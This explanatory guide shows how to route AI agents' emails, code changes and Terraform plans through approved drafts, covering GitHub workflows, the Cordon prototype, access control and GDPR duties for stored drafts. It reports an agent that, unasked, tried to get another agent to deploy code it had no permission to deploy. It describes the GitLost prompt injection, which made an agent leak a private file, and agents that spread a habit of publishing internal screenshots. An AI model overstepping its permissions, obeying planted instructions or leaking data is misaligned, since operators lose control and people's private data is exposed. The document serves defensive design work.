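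Despite its name, this mode only previews output and does not hold drafts for release. GitHub recommends running the workflow on a real event, reading the preview, adjusting the instructions and repeating this until the output looks right, then turning the mode off. The next run produces new output, which may differ from anything the shop has read. A good preview is therefore a reason to trust the configuration, but it can't count as approval of a particular draft. The shop's own add-on jobs receive a signal that preview mode is on, but they will send real messages during a test unless they contain code that acts on it.

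The threat scan runs between the agent's job and the job with write permission. By default, a language model reads the proposed operations, the code changes and the workflow's purpose. It looks for exposed secrets, malicious code and signs that hidden instructions have manipulated the agent. GitHub's *Threat Detection* states that any finding blocks the writes, as does a failure of the scan itself. GitHub's newer product overview instead mentions a "configured block or review policy", so the shop should check how its own version behaves.

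The scan uses the same AI engine as the agent unless the shop chooses another, so an instruction that manipulated the agent might also get past the scanner. Choosing a different model reduces this risk, and the shop can add conventional tools that search for secrets or known code flaws. The documentation gives no detection rates, so the scan is best seen as an extra safeguard beyond the agent's lack of write permission.

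### Cordon

GitHub's design covers a fixed list of operations, and most of its checks apply to one request at a time. Cordon, a prototype by Chen and colleagues, extends the separation to other tools and validates the whole task before releasing anything. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies a similar idea to data-analysis agents, whose updates take effect only after validation.

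Cordon treats reversible changes differently from outward actions. When the agent edits or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a shadow copy of the workspace. The agent reads from that copy, so it can build on its own changes while the real files stay unchanged. If validation succeeds, Cordon applies the changes to the real files; otherwise, it discards them.

The shadow copy also shows what a command did. In one test case, an agent investigating a checkout fault ran a helper command that looked routine but added data to the settings for remote logins. The request didn't show this, but the altered file appeared in the shadow copy and Cordon blocked the change.

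Messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results it is based on, the authority for sending it and whether it has been sent. Each entry also has an idempotency key, a unique label that helps prevent the same message from being sent twice after a crash.

In the outage example, an agent summarises a log containing an API key and drafts a chat message from the summary. A filter that searches outgoing text finds the key only if it appears in the message. Cordon catches the secret through the link to earlier results. It records that the summary came from the log and the message from the summary, and it blocks any such path from a secret to an unauthorised destination. The drawback is that a harmless summary, such as "the payment server ran out of memory", may also need someone's approval because it comes from the same log.

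In the test of 45 risky workflows, the adapted versions of existing defences missed 26 and detected 5 only after the harm. Cordon's perfect score should be treated with caution because Chen and colleagues built both the workflows and the adapted defences. They also chose risks that span several steps, which Cordon was designed to catch, and used only one model and one agent product. Even if the workflows had been a random sample of real risks, a system that misses 6% of such risks would get a perfect score about one time in sixteen.

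In tests of ordinary work, using parts of two standard benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it. The researchers did not report how often Cordon held up harmless actions, which matters a great deal to the people who would have to approve them.

A smaller test examined what rejected drafts leave behind. Cordon cleaned up fully in all 15 trials, and the agent could resume work each time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, partly because it ignores files that Git does not track. Even a more thorough Git clean-up failed in three trials because it did not restore file permissions. A team that rejects an agent's work should therefore discard the whole workspace instead of trying to clean it up.

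Cordon's protection ends where its view ends. It cannot hold back an action by a plugin that bypasses it.

### Code: a branch and a pull request

On GitHub, the permission to write a repository's contents covers both pushing a branch and merging a pull request. An agent that can save the corrected invoicing code to a branch can therefore also merge it into the main branch, unless the shop protects the main branch. The protection should require another party's approval, and the agent's account must not be able to bypass or change it.

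The shop does not have to give the agent this permission. With safe outputs, the agent produces a file of changes and another job opens the pull request. Alternatively, the agent can work in a fork, a separate copy of the repository, as outside contributors to open-source projects do.

Automated tests can also put a draft into effect before it is reviewed. Opening a pull request often starts these tests, which run the agent's code. If the test machine has a password for the live payment database, the code can change real records before a reviewer opens the draft. Tests on unapproved code should use invented data and have no access to live credentials.

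### Email: a drafts folder

Whether an agent can be allowed to save email drafts but not send them depends on the mail provider. Gmail has no permission for drafting alone. An agent with the `gmail.compose` permission, which Google describes as "Manage drafts and send emails", can call both the function that creates a draft and the function that sends one.

Leaving out a send tool is a weaker safeguard than withholding permission to send, as Google's ready-made Gmail connector for AI agents shows. Google's setup guide lists nine tools, including one that creates drafts but none that sends them. The connector still requests the `gmail.compose` permission, which covers sending as well as drafting. If the agent can also run commands on the machine that stores the resulting token, it might use the token to send mail directly.

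The list of tools can also change. Another copy of Google's guide mentions a tool that creates mail filters. A new filter applies to incoming mail immediately, so there is no draft to review.

A shop that uses Gmail should not give the agent its Gmail access token. The agent can submit its text to the shop's own queue, and a small service can create the Gmail draft or send the message after approval.

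Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use Outlook mailboxes, requires the `Mail.ReadWrite` permission to create a draft and `Mail.Send` to send an existing one. Microsoft lists no alternative to `Mail.Send`, so an agent with only `Mail.ReadWrite` can create drafts but can't send them. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation for a commercial connector, explains that the connector leaves out `Mail.Send` so that a person has to send each message from Outlook.

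Three gaps remain:

- **Edits after approval.** `Mail.ReadWrite` lets the agent change a draft at any time, and Microsoft's send function takes no text of its own. It sends whatever the folder contains at that moment. The release service should send its own copy of the approved text or check that the draft is unchanged.
- **Edits to received mail.** An agent could rewrite the customer's original message, which the reviewer uses to judge the reply. According to Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026), such edits will need a higher permission from 31 December 2026.
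- **Other permissions.** An agent that can write to a calendar can still reach customers, because Outlook sends an invitation when a program creates an event with attendees.

The release service's own credential also needs limits. If an administrator grants `Mail.Send` to an application in its own right, the application can send as any user in the organisation unless the administrator restricts it to certain mailboxes. Recipients may be unable to tell that the application sent the message. Microsoft notes that a message sent under its "Send As" permission carries no sign that someone else sent it.

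### Configuration: a saved Terraform plan

Many companies manage firewalls and cloud servers with Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp. Engineers describe the settings they want in text files. Terraform compares these files with the live system and with its state file, a record of what it manages, then produces a plan of the changes needed. It can save the plan to a file and apply it later.

A saved Terraform plan makes a good draft because it lists specific actions, such as "add this firewall rule". Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation, so reviewers have to approve it beforehand. The agent should write only the configuration files. A separate job should create the plan, and reviewers should read a version generated from the saved plan file.

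Making a plan can also do harm, because Terraform needs access to the live system to read its current settings and some configurations run other programs during planning. The planning job should therefore use read-only credentials and run in isolation.

HashiCorp warns that the saved plan file holds the full configuration and the values in the planned changes, including sensitive ones, in readable form. Marking a database password as sensitive hides it on the screen but not in the file. Newer versions of Terraform offer "ephemeral" values, which are not saved in either the plan file or the state file.

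If someone has written the credentials for the state file's storage into the configuration, the plan can include them too. An agent that can read the plan might then gain the access that the separation was meant to deny it. The shop should supply those credentials another way and limit who may read the plan.

Terraform will not apply a saved plan if another operation has changed the state file since the plan was made. It returns an error saying that the plan is stale, and someone has to make a new one. This can be a nuisance when many systems share a state file, because a change to a web server also invalidates a waiting firewall plan. Separate state files reduce the problem.

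The check does not detect changes made outside Terraform. If a colleague changes the firewall by hand in the cloud provider's control panel, the state file stays the same and Terraform still accepts the old plan, so the release process needs its own check of the live settings.

### The record kept with each draft

Branches, mailboxes and plan files store different things, so the shop needs a record in the same format for every draft. The following fields are enough to start with.

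| Field | What it holds | Example: reply to the customer who paid twice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent, its version and the run that produced the draft | Support agent, version 12, run 4182 |
| Requester | The person who asked for the work | The employee who assigned the case |
| Digest | A short fingerprint of the exact content | Computed from the recipient, subject, text and attachments |
| Base version | The version of the live data or system the agent worked from | The payment record as it stood at 10:14 |
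| Source record | The data the agent read to write the draft | Two payments, one order and the refund policy |
| Expiry date | The last moment at which release is allowed | The end of the next working day |
| Status | The draft's place in the process | In review |

For code, the base version is the commit (saved version of the code) the agent started from. For a Terraform plan, it is the version of the state file, plus any live settings that the shop checks separately.

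The store should fill in these fields itself, because an agent could get them wrong. It can compute the digest when the draft arrives and build the source record from the log of the agent's tool calls. Chen and colleagues take the same approach in Cordon, which records what each tool returned instead of relying on the model's explanation.

A draft's expiry date should reflect how quickly the facts in it change. A reply about a refund may be wrong by tomorrow, while a correction to a help page can wait for weeks. Expiry ends only the permission to release the draft. How long the shop may keep the text is a separate data protection question.

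The status may change only in these ways:

| Status | Meaning | May change to |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | The agent has submitted the draft | In review, expired, replaced |
| In review | A person or an automated check is examining it | Approved, rejected, expired, replaced |
| Approved | The necessary approvers have consented | Released, rejected, expired, replaced |
| Released | The draft has taken effect | Nothing |
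| Rejected | An approver has refused it or withdrawn consent | Nothing |
| Expired | The expiry date passed before release | Nothing |
| Replaced | A newer version has taken its place | Nothing |

An approved draft cannot be edited. If anyone changes even one word, the store creates a new draft with its own digest and marks the old one as replaced. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a harmless email and then add a refund. Drafts in the autonomous tier go through the same process, except that an automated check replaces the human approver.

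The agent may submit drafts and replace its own drafts, since replacing a draft can stop a release but can't cause one. Only the review system may record an approval or a rejection, and only the release service may mark a draft as released. The store should keep every earlier status, along with when it was set and which person or program set it.

A crash can leave a draft's status wrong. Suppose the release service sends the refund email but crashes before recording the release. The draft is still marked as approved, so a simple retry would send the customer a second copy. Cordon resends only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not go through. The shop's service can check the mailbox's Sent Items folder for the message and leave the case to a person if the result is unclear.

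## Controlling access when drafts contain production data

Production data is the live data of a running service, including data about its customers and staff. An agent can often read production data that its reviewers can't. For example, a draft reply to a customer who paid twice shows the payment details to everyone who can open the review queue, and rejecting the draft doesn't undo that exposure.

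In 2026, agents leaked many companies' data while trying to help reviewers. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports that coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on GitHub. Developers had asked the agents for before-and-after screenshots of their changes. GitHub's image upload works in a web browser, but the agents used a command line, so they put the images in public repositories, where reviewers and everyone else could see them. One manufacturer's images included a utility company's billing records.

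Ordinary audits could easily miss these leaks, because in 93% of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the company's GitHub account. Blocking unknown websites wouldn't have helped, because a coding agent needs to reach GitHub. Reviewers need a private place for screenshots, and the agent's credential should not allow it to create public repositories. Glow has a commercial interest in such findings, but these remedies are sensible even if its count is too high.

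### Who may read a draft

The safest default is to let people read a draft only if they may read every source the agent used to write it. If the agent read *n* sources, and R₁ to Rₙ are the groups of people allowed to read each one, the draft's readers are

R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ,

which means the people who belong to every group.

The rule comes from information flow control, a long-established approach in computer security. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a version for agents. Each piece of data carries tags that record where it came from, such as the name of a private repository. An agent may read data only if it has all of the data's tags, and it may write only to destinations that have all of the agent's tags. An agent cleared to read a private repository therefore can't write to a public page, even if the text is harmless.

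Suppose the reply to the customer draws on order histories, which 40 people can read; payment records, which 12 can read; and fraud notes, which 8 can read. Only people with access to all three sources can read the draft, so it can have at most 8 readers. If 6 of those 8 can read payment records, and 5 of those 6 can read order histories, then 5 people can read the draft.

The number of people entitled to see every source an agent reads can fall to zero. If the shop had 100 employees and granted access at random, an average of only 0.4 people would be entitled to all three sources. Real access rights overlap much more because they follow people's jobs, but each additional source can shrink the group and never enlarge it.

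The requester may not be one of the five. An employee who can't open the fraud notes could learn what is in them by asking the agent for a reply. To prevent this, the shop can run the agent with no more read access than the requester has, or show the requester only that a draft is waiting.

The rule is sometimes stricter than necessary. If the agent opened the fraud notes but used nothing from them, still only five people can read the draft. This can be justified, because an immediate refund suggests that the notes contain no warning. But often the agent read more than it needed, and if it hadn't opened the fraud notes, up to 12 people could have reviewed the reply.

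The shop should therefore limit what the agent can read. By default, GitHub lets its workflow agents read the current repository and public ones, and requires an extra credential for other private repositories. With that credential, the agent can read every repository it covers unless the workflow restricts access, so the shop should list the permitted repositories by name.

This rule covers people who read the draft before release. The customer can't access any of the three databases, so the shop needs a separate rule for what it can tell customers. It can tell them about their own payments but probably not about its fraud notes, and the approver has to check the email for both kinds of information.

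### When the best reviewer lacks access

Suppose the employee who knows the refund rules best can read order histories but not payment records or fraud notes. Giving that person permanent access to both databases to review one email would expose thousands of other customers' records, and the shop has several alternatives.

| Remedy | What the reviewer sees | What it costs the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
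| Store a reference | A link to the payment, which opens only for people entitled to see it | Without access, the reviewer can't check the amount |
| Mask values | Stand-ins such as "Customer A" or a partly hidden card number | The reviewer can check the reasoning but not the real values |
| Show a redacted view | The draft with whole passages removed | The reviewer can't judge those passages or how the rest depends on them |
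| Use a cleared reviewer | The whole draft | The wait is longer, and the reviewer may know less about refunds |
| Inherit sensitivity labels | The whole draft or nothing, depending on its label | A strict label can exclude a useful reviewer |

A draft can refer to production data instead of copying it. The stored draft contains a placeholder for the refund amount, and the review screen looks up the value using the viewer's own access rights. If the shop later withdraws someone's access to payments, that person also loses access to the amounts in old drafts. However, the email can change after approval if the payment record changes, so the placeholder should point to a fixed version of the record. The surrounding words can also reveal private information. For example, "We are sorry about the fraud check on [payment 2]" reveals the check even to someone who can't open the link.

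Masking can hide the values a reviewer needs to compare. If every amount appears as "$••", the reviewer can't tell whether a refund matches the payment. Consistent stand-ins solve this by giving equal amounts the same label, so two equal payments both appear as "$A" and a refund of a different amount appears as "$B". Stand-ins don't guarantee anonymity, because a colleague who remembers the only customer to order twelve garden chairs last week may still recognise the case.

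A reviewer who sees a redacted draft can't check the hidden passages, so someone with access must review them. The shop could have the refund expert check the reasoning in a masked version and a cleared colleague check the names and amounts. This takes two people's time, but each can judge the part they see.

Cleared reviewers can also become a bottleneck. If thirty such drafts arrive each day and each takes ten minutes to review, five reviewers would each spend an hour a day on them. If all 40 people with access to order histories shared the work, each would spend seven and a half minutes a day.

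A sensitivity label is a marking such as "Confidential" that software uses to decide who may open or share a file. A draft can inherit the strictest label among its sources and keep it in any other system that enforces the label. But a label that only ranks secrecy can't record who may read each source. Payment records and personnel files might both be "Confidential" but open to different groups. A draft that used both would also be labeled "Confidential", and either group might be able to read it. Separate tags for each source, as in GitHub Next's design, avoid this problem.

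Labels also fail if software doesn't enforce them. In early 2026 a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an AI assistant for office software, let it summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders, though not in their inboxes. Microsoft confirmed the fault in a statement that WFMD, an American radio station, published on its website. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* says the fault was discovered on 21 January and bypassed companies' data loss prevention policies, which are meant to stop sensitive data from spreading.

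The known harm was limited. According to GMX, England's National Health Service told BBC News that the processed emails stayed with their creators and that the fault had not exposed patient information. But the labels failed in the folder where an email agent would normally keep its drafts. A company that relies on labels should put a labelled dummy email in each folder, ask its AI tools about those emails, and repeat the test after updates.

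### Why secret scanners miss summaries

A secret scanner searches text for known secrets or recognisable patterns, such as the format of an API key. GitHub (2025) scans agents' tool calls that involve public repositories, including what the agents read and write. Its threat scan also covers staged drafts.

Like the filter in the outage example, these checks miss information that an agent has paraphrased. Suppose the fraud notes read, "Three disputed cards, probably stolen." The agent might then draft, "Please hold this refund until the customer proves the card is theirs." The draft contains no card number and no phrase from the notes, but any reader can tell that the shop suspects the customer.

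Chen and colleagues point out that scanning outgoing text is also unreliable when an agent encodes a secret or when the meaning depends on several messages. PixelLeak showed that a text-only scanner can't find billing records in a screenshot.

A language model might recognise the sentence about the refund as sensitive, but it can't tell from the text alone whether the sentence is a leak, because that depends on who will read it. Tracking the draft's sources, as Cordon does, settles this without anyone interpreting the sentence. The shop still needs a scanner, because a working password doesn't belong in a draft even if every reader is entitled to know it.

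### GitLost

*GitLost* (6 July 2026), by Levi of Noma, a company that sells security products for AI agents, showed how an agent with broad read access could expose private data to the public. Noma's researchers set up a GitHub workflow that answered issues in a public repository and could also read the organisation's private repositories. The agent followed instructions hidden in an issue that anyone could have written and posted the contents of a private file in its public reply, and GitHub's safeguards did not stop it.

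The researchers used test repositories, so the experiment shows that the leak was possible but not how often it happened in practice. The leak depended on three conditions: the agent could read private data, it read text from strangers, and it could publish a reply without a person's approval. An agent that answers public bug reports has to read strangers' text, so its access to private repositories is usually the easiest condition to remove. Noma's workflow had more access than GitHub's defaults allow.

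Human approval would also have helped, but only if the approver knew where the text came from, because an introduction to a private project can look much like one to a public project. A source record listing the private repository would have made the problem obvious.

GitHub has been adding stronger controls. GitHub Next wrote that its software tracked the movement of private data but did not yet prevent leaks to unauthorised destinations. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change of 12 July, adds a setting that turns off protections against moving private data to public places, which implies that the protections are otherwise on. A workflow in GitHub's strict mode can't turn them all off, but it can exempt named tools, so reviewers should check workflows for these exemptions.

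### Testing drafts with live data

Reviewers often want to see a code change or configuration edit work on realistic data before they approve it. Testing the change may then require production data, and the test results can put that data into the draft. Teams can limit this exposure in several ways.

| Method | What it is good for | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data: invented records | Routine tests that need no real customers | It omits cases nobody thought of |
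| Masked copy: real records with identifying details replaced | Comparing old and new code on realistic cases | The remaining details may identify someone |
| Read-only replica: a continuously updated copy that accepts no edits | Checking calculations on current data | The test can still read and leak everything |
| Database branch: a separate, writable version of the database | Testing changes to records or to the database's structure | It holds real data if its parent does |
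| Preview site: a temporary website running the draft code | Checking pages and forms | Outsiders may find it, or it may send real emails |
| Time-limited credential: access that expires automatically | Any test that must use real data | Data that someone has already copied stays copied |

The shop can first test its invoice correction on invented invoices, such as ones with amounts that fall exactly on a rounding boundary, without putting any customer's details at risk. These tests won't find a problem caused by an old discount that everyone has forgotten, because no one will think to include it. Microsoft's tests missed the Outlook defect for a similar reason.

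A small sample of real invoices may miss the problem too. If the old discount affects one invoice in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one. A masked copy of 500,000 invoices would include about 50 affected invoices. The masking must leave the amounts unchanged, or the test won't show whether the rounding is right. But an unchanged amount might identify a customer if it is unusual, such as a total of $48,210.37.

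A separate test job can run the old and new code on the masked copy and report, for example, that 3,214 invoices changed, none by more than one cent. This is better evidence than a few screenshots, and it keeps customers' invoices out of the draft because the reviewer doesn't need to see them. The job should withhold totals that cover only a few customers, since a total for one customer reveals that customer's data.

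A read-only replica prevents accidental edits but doesn't keep data confidential, because an agent that can read it can still copy a customer's address into its draft. If a test needs the replica, the shop can give the test job a credential that expires after fifteen minutes and covers only the necessary tables. The agent should receive the results but not the credential.

Database branches and preview sites are useful when a test has to write data. The shop should create the branch from a masked copy where possible, require a login for the preview, and delete both after the review. It should disconnect the preview from live email and payment services, because testing the invoice page could otherwise send invoices to real customers. Data protection law can restrict the use of customers' data in test copies.

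The same approach works for firewall rules. A test job can check a proposed rule against last week's connection records and report how many legitimate connections it would have blocked. The reviewer sees the count but not the customers' network addresses. A Terraform plan file needs tighter access controls than this report because it can contain passwords in plain text.

### Access through other agents

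An agent may be able to exceed its own permissions by asking another agent for help. Clinton describes such a case at Anthropic, where an agent investigates faults that trigger alerts and sometimes writes a fix. This agent can read production logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it can't deploy code.

After a model upgrade, the agent used the company's Slack to ask another Claude agent to push the fix. Nobody had told it to do this. The second agent could write code, and the attempt reached human review, where a reviewer caught it. The upgrade had changed the agent's behaviour but not its permissions. Clinton concludes that limits should apply to access and actions, and not depend on a model's instructions or on what people believe the model can do.

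Data can travel the same way. The shop's firewall agent may have no access to customer records, but it can still get them if the support agent answers its questions. To find out what an agent can reach, the shop should list its permissions, add those of every agent it can message, and continue with the agents those can message until the list stops growing. If ten agents share a channel and answer every request, each can in effect use all ten sets of permissions.

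When agents pass information to each other, its source records should go with it. Suppose an incident agent reads a log containing customers' addresses and sends a summary to a coding agent, which then writes a pull request. If the pull request's source record lists only the chat message, people who aren't allowed to read the log may be shown the pull request. The message should list what its sender had read, and the coding agent's draft should inherit that list.

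Bad workarounds can also spread between agents. At one software vendor in the PixelLeak investigation, agents began publishing review screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as reusable instructions, and they went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

One way to limit delegation is to let the receiving agent use only the permissions it shares with the sender. Under that rule, the second Anthropic agent could not have deployed the fix on the first agent's behalf. But the rule also blocks a lot of useful delegation, because agents often ask for help when they lack access themselves. Anthropic still lets its agents work together on the same channels people use, and it logs every message between them. An organization that does the same should require the receiving agent to return a draft, so that a request from another agent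 can't bypass human approval.

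## Data protection duties for stored drafts

For the shop's customers in Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union (2016) adopted, governs whether the shop may keep a draft and for how long, even if few people can read it. The regulation covers organisations based in the EU and many others that sell to people there. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU, so most of these duties apply there too.

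### Why an unsent email counts

The GDPR applies to the "processing" of personal data. Article 4 defines this as any operation on such data, and its examples include recording, storage, alteration, consultation and disclosure by transmission. The shop is therefore processing the customer's data when the agent looks up the two payments and writes its reply, while the draft is stored, when a reviewer opens it, and when the email is sent. The definition doesn't require a document to take effect or reach anyone, so the GDPR still covers a rejected reply until the shop deletes it.

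Information about an identifiable person is personal data even if it is false, and even if it gives a case number instead of a name, as long as the shop can look up whose case it is. A firewall rule usually contains no personal data, but a pull request does if its author pasted in a real invoice as a test case. The names of requesters and approvers are also personal data.

The law puts the duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Here, the controller is the shop. An agent has no legal duties of its own, so the shop is responsible for whatever the agent writes.

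### Guidance on agents and the Digital Omnibus

Regulators are still working out how these rules apply to agents. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report in January 2026, but Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the report expressly states it is not guidance. The ICO plans to hold industry workshops and issue new guidance on automated decisions. In May the ICO (2026) added dedicated guidance on agents to its plans for 2026/27.

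The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is where the EU's national data protection regulators agree common positions. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) promised joint guidelines with the European Commission during 2026 on how the EU's AI Act and data protection law fit together.

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, gives more detail in its 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It covers the distinctive issues that agents raise in data processing, without judging specific uses. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the guidance connects the GDPR's duties to features such as autonomy and memory. Memory matters for drafts because an agent that remembers a rejected reply may repeat the error in the next one.

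The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, has not yet changed any of the rules described here. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks must wait until the European Parliament agrees its own position. The Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data, so a draft with masked names would remain personal data for a shop that can reverse the masking.

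### The seven duties applied to one email

To use the data, the shop needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. Answering a customer about a double payment is normally necessary to perform the contract of sale. For the internal review, the shop can rely on its legitimate interest in catching errors, provided that the customer's interests don't outweigh it. If the customer explains that she paid twice because she was in hospital, that is health data, and Article 9 requires an additional justification. Neither a contract nor a legitimate interest is enough, so the agent should leave the hospital stay out of its reply.

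Under purpose limitation, the shop may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. Writing to a customer about her own payments is plainly compatible. Keeping the rejected draft of an email to her to train the next version of the agent is a new purpose, and under Article 6(4) the shop must consider how closely the two purposes are linked, what the customer would expect, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect her, and what safeguards exist.

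Data minimisation limits the draft to what the reply needs, such as two amounts and two dates rather than three years of orders. It also applies to the record of the draft's sources. An entry such as "Payments 8841 and 8842, read at 10:14" shows the reviewer where the facts came from without making another copy of them.

The accuracy requirement is hard to apply to drafts because reviewers reject many of them for being wrong. Under Article 5, whether data is accurate depends on its purpose. A draft that wrongly says the customer paid three times is still an accurate record of what the agent wrote. The shop can keep it as that record if it marks the draft as rejected, notes the correct number of payments, and stops other agents from using the draft as a source of facts.

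Storage limitation means the shop may keep the draft in identifiable form only as long as it has a reason to. Security requires protection suited to the risk, including the reading permissions and masking already described. The last duty, accountability, requires the shop to be able to show that it meets the other six. It needs a written register of its processing, with deletion periods where possible, and some evidence that deletion happens.

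### Digi: a useful copy kept too long

*Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (C-77/21), a 2022 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, illustrates the risk of keeping temporary copies. After a server fault in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, copied the details of about a third of its private customers into a test database to investigate the fault. It left the copy in place until September 2019, when an "ethical hacker" reported having accessed the data of roughly 322,000 people.

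The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forints. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the regulator objected that Digi had stored data for almost a year and a half without a purpose, and found that the failure to delete the database had directly allowed the breach.

Digi's appeal led the CJEU to rule that a company may copy customer data to test a system and correct errors if that purpose is compatible with the one the data was collected for. The court saw a link between the two purposes, since faults in the customer database could disrupt the service people had paid for, but left the final assessment to the Hungarian court. The CJEU also ruled that the company may not keep the copy for longer than the tests and corrections require.

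A rejected draft is a similar copy. The shop may keep it for a while to find out why the agent proposed the wrong refund, but that reason ends once someone has fixed the fault. Keeping it because it might help test a future model would be hard to defend, since that purpose has no end date. The judgment is a limited guide because it concerned a complete customer database and didn't specify how many days a copy may be kept. British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

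### What a customer can obtain

Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The shop has one month to answer, or up to three for complex requests. Two CJEU cases help show which parts of a rejected draft the customer can get.

*YS* (C-141/12, decided in 2014) concerned a form of staging. In the Dutch immigration service, case officers without authority to sign decisions wrote drafts for senior colleagues and attached notes explaining the reasons. Applicants for residence permits asked to see these notes. The court held that the facts about an applicant were personal data, including any facts within the legal analysis, but the analysis itself was not. It reasoned that the analysis was information about how the law applied to the applicant's situation, and that the applicant could not check its accuracy as they could check a date of birth.

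In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam asked for his script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and this includes opinions as well as facts.

The two judgments conflict because an explanation of why someone does not qualify for a refund can be both a legal analysis and an assessment of that person. *Nowak* is the later and broader ruling. The safer reading is that the shop can withhold its interpretation of its own rules, but not its opinions of the customer. The following table applies this reading to a rejected reply and its attached notes.

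| Text in the rejected draft | Can the customer obtain it? | Can the customer correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| "You paid $80 on 3 May and again on 4 May" | Yes | Yes, if a date or amount is wrong |
| "This customer is probably committing fraud" | Yes, unless an exemption applies | She can dispute it and correct the facts behind it |
| "Our policy covers only payments from the same card" | No, because it isn't about her | No |
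| "She used a second card, so the policy does not apply" | The fact about the card, but probably not the reasoning | The fact about the card |

A reviewer's comment such as "wrong tone, rewrite" assesses the work of an agent, which is not a person, so it differs from the examiner's comments in *Nowak*. If an employee had written the draft, the comment would be that employee's personal data.

*YS* also allowed the Dutch authorities to answer with a full summary instead of a copy of the note. The shop shouldn't rely on that, because the case was decided under an older law and the CJEU held in 2023 (C-487/21) that a "copy" under the GDPR means a faithful reproduction of the data. That can require providing extracts or whole documents if the customer needs them to understand the data.

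There are several exemptions:

- The copy must not harm other people's rights, so the shop can remove another customer's details. It can't usually refuse the whole request for that reason.
- The shop can charge for or refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it has to prove that it is.
- National laws add further exemptions. Britain's cover legal privilege, information whose release would prejudice the prevention of crime, and records of what an organisation intends to offer in a negotiation with the person asking.

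The British exemption for negotiations could let the shop withhold a draft that says "offer $50, but go up to $100" if releasing it would weaken the shop's position. The crime exemption might cover the fraud note. Customers generally can't demand the reviewer's name. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank (C-579/21), the CJEU held that people can learn when and why staff consulted their data, but can learn which employees did so only if they need the names to exercise their rights.

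The Omnibus may widen the second exemption. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council wants to simplify the handling of "unfounded or excessive" requests. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), refers to requests made with a demonstrable "abusive intention". It is unclear how courts would apply that to a customer who wants old drafts as evidence for a lawsuit.

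### Correcting and erasing a draft

*Nowak* sensibly limits corrections. An exam candidate can't use data protection law to replace wrong answers with right ones, because the script exists to show what the candidate knew on the day. The candidate could object if the examiners had mixed up two scripts. Similarly, the customer can't make the shop rewrite what its agent proposed in May, but she can ask it to record that the claim was false. The shop should also check where the error came from. If the payment database is wrong and the shop corrects only the draft, the agent will repeat the mistake.

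If the draft is still awaiting release, the shop should replace it with a corrected version, which needs its own approval.

The customer can demand erasure under Article 17 when the shop no longer needs the data, or when she successfully objects to the shop's reliance on its legitimate interests. If she asks on day 10 of a 30-day retention period, the shop would have to show compelling grounds for keeping this particular email, and a policy of keeping every email for 30 days is a weak reason. Deleting the draft early is simpler unless it is part of a dispute or an unfinished investigation. Article 17 makes exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims, among other things.

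### Where copies survive

Deleting a draft from the review queue may leave its text in half a dozen other places.

| Place | What it may hold | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Earlier versions, and commits from a deleted branch | Keep personal data out of code; delete old email versions together |
| Notifications | The opening lines of the draft, in email or chat | Send a link without a preview |
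| Logs | Everything the agent read and every version it wrote | Log record numbers instead of contents |
| Backups | The whole draft store as it was last month | Overwrite backups on a fixed cycle |
| Reviewer's mailbox | Forwarded drafts and downloaded attachments | Have people comment in the draft store |
| Model provider's records | The instructions and data sent to the model, and its output | Agree a short retention period in the contract |

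Code needs particular care because everyone who has copied a Git repository also has its history. Removing a customer's invoice from the shop's own copy doesn't remove it from the other copies.

Backups extend the retention period for drafts. If the draft store deletes a draft after 30 days and each backup lasts 35, the text can survive for 65 days. The shop should therefore tell customers that it keeps their data for up to 65 days. Restoring an old backup also brings back deleted drafts, so the shop needs a list of deleted draft numbers to delete them again after a restore.

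A court can stop a provider from deleting data as promised. In May 2025 the US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the duty lasted until that September. The order did not affect business customers whose contracts said OpenAI would not retain their data at all. Such a contract is worth paying for when drafts are sensitive.

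### A retention schedule

The GDPR does not specify how many days drafts may be kept, so the shop has to choose retention periods and justify them. The following periods are reasonable starting points for customer emails. Each runs from the day the draft reached its final status.

| Draft | How long to keep the text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 30 days in the draft store; the sent email moves to the customer's file | Most release errors should surface within a month, and after that the store holds a needless duplicate |
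| Rejected | 30 days | Staff need time to find out why the agent went wrong |
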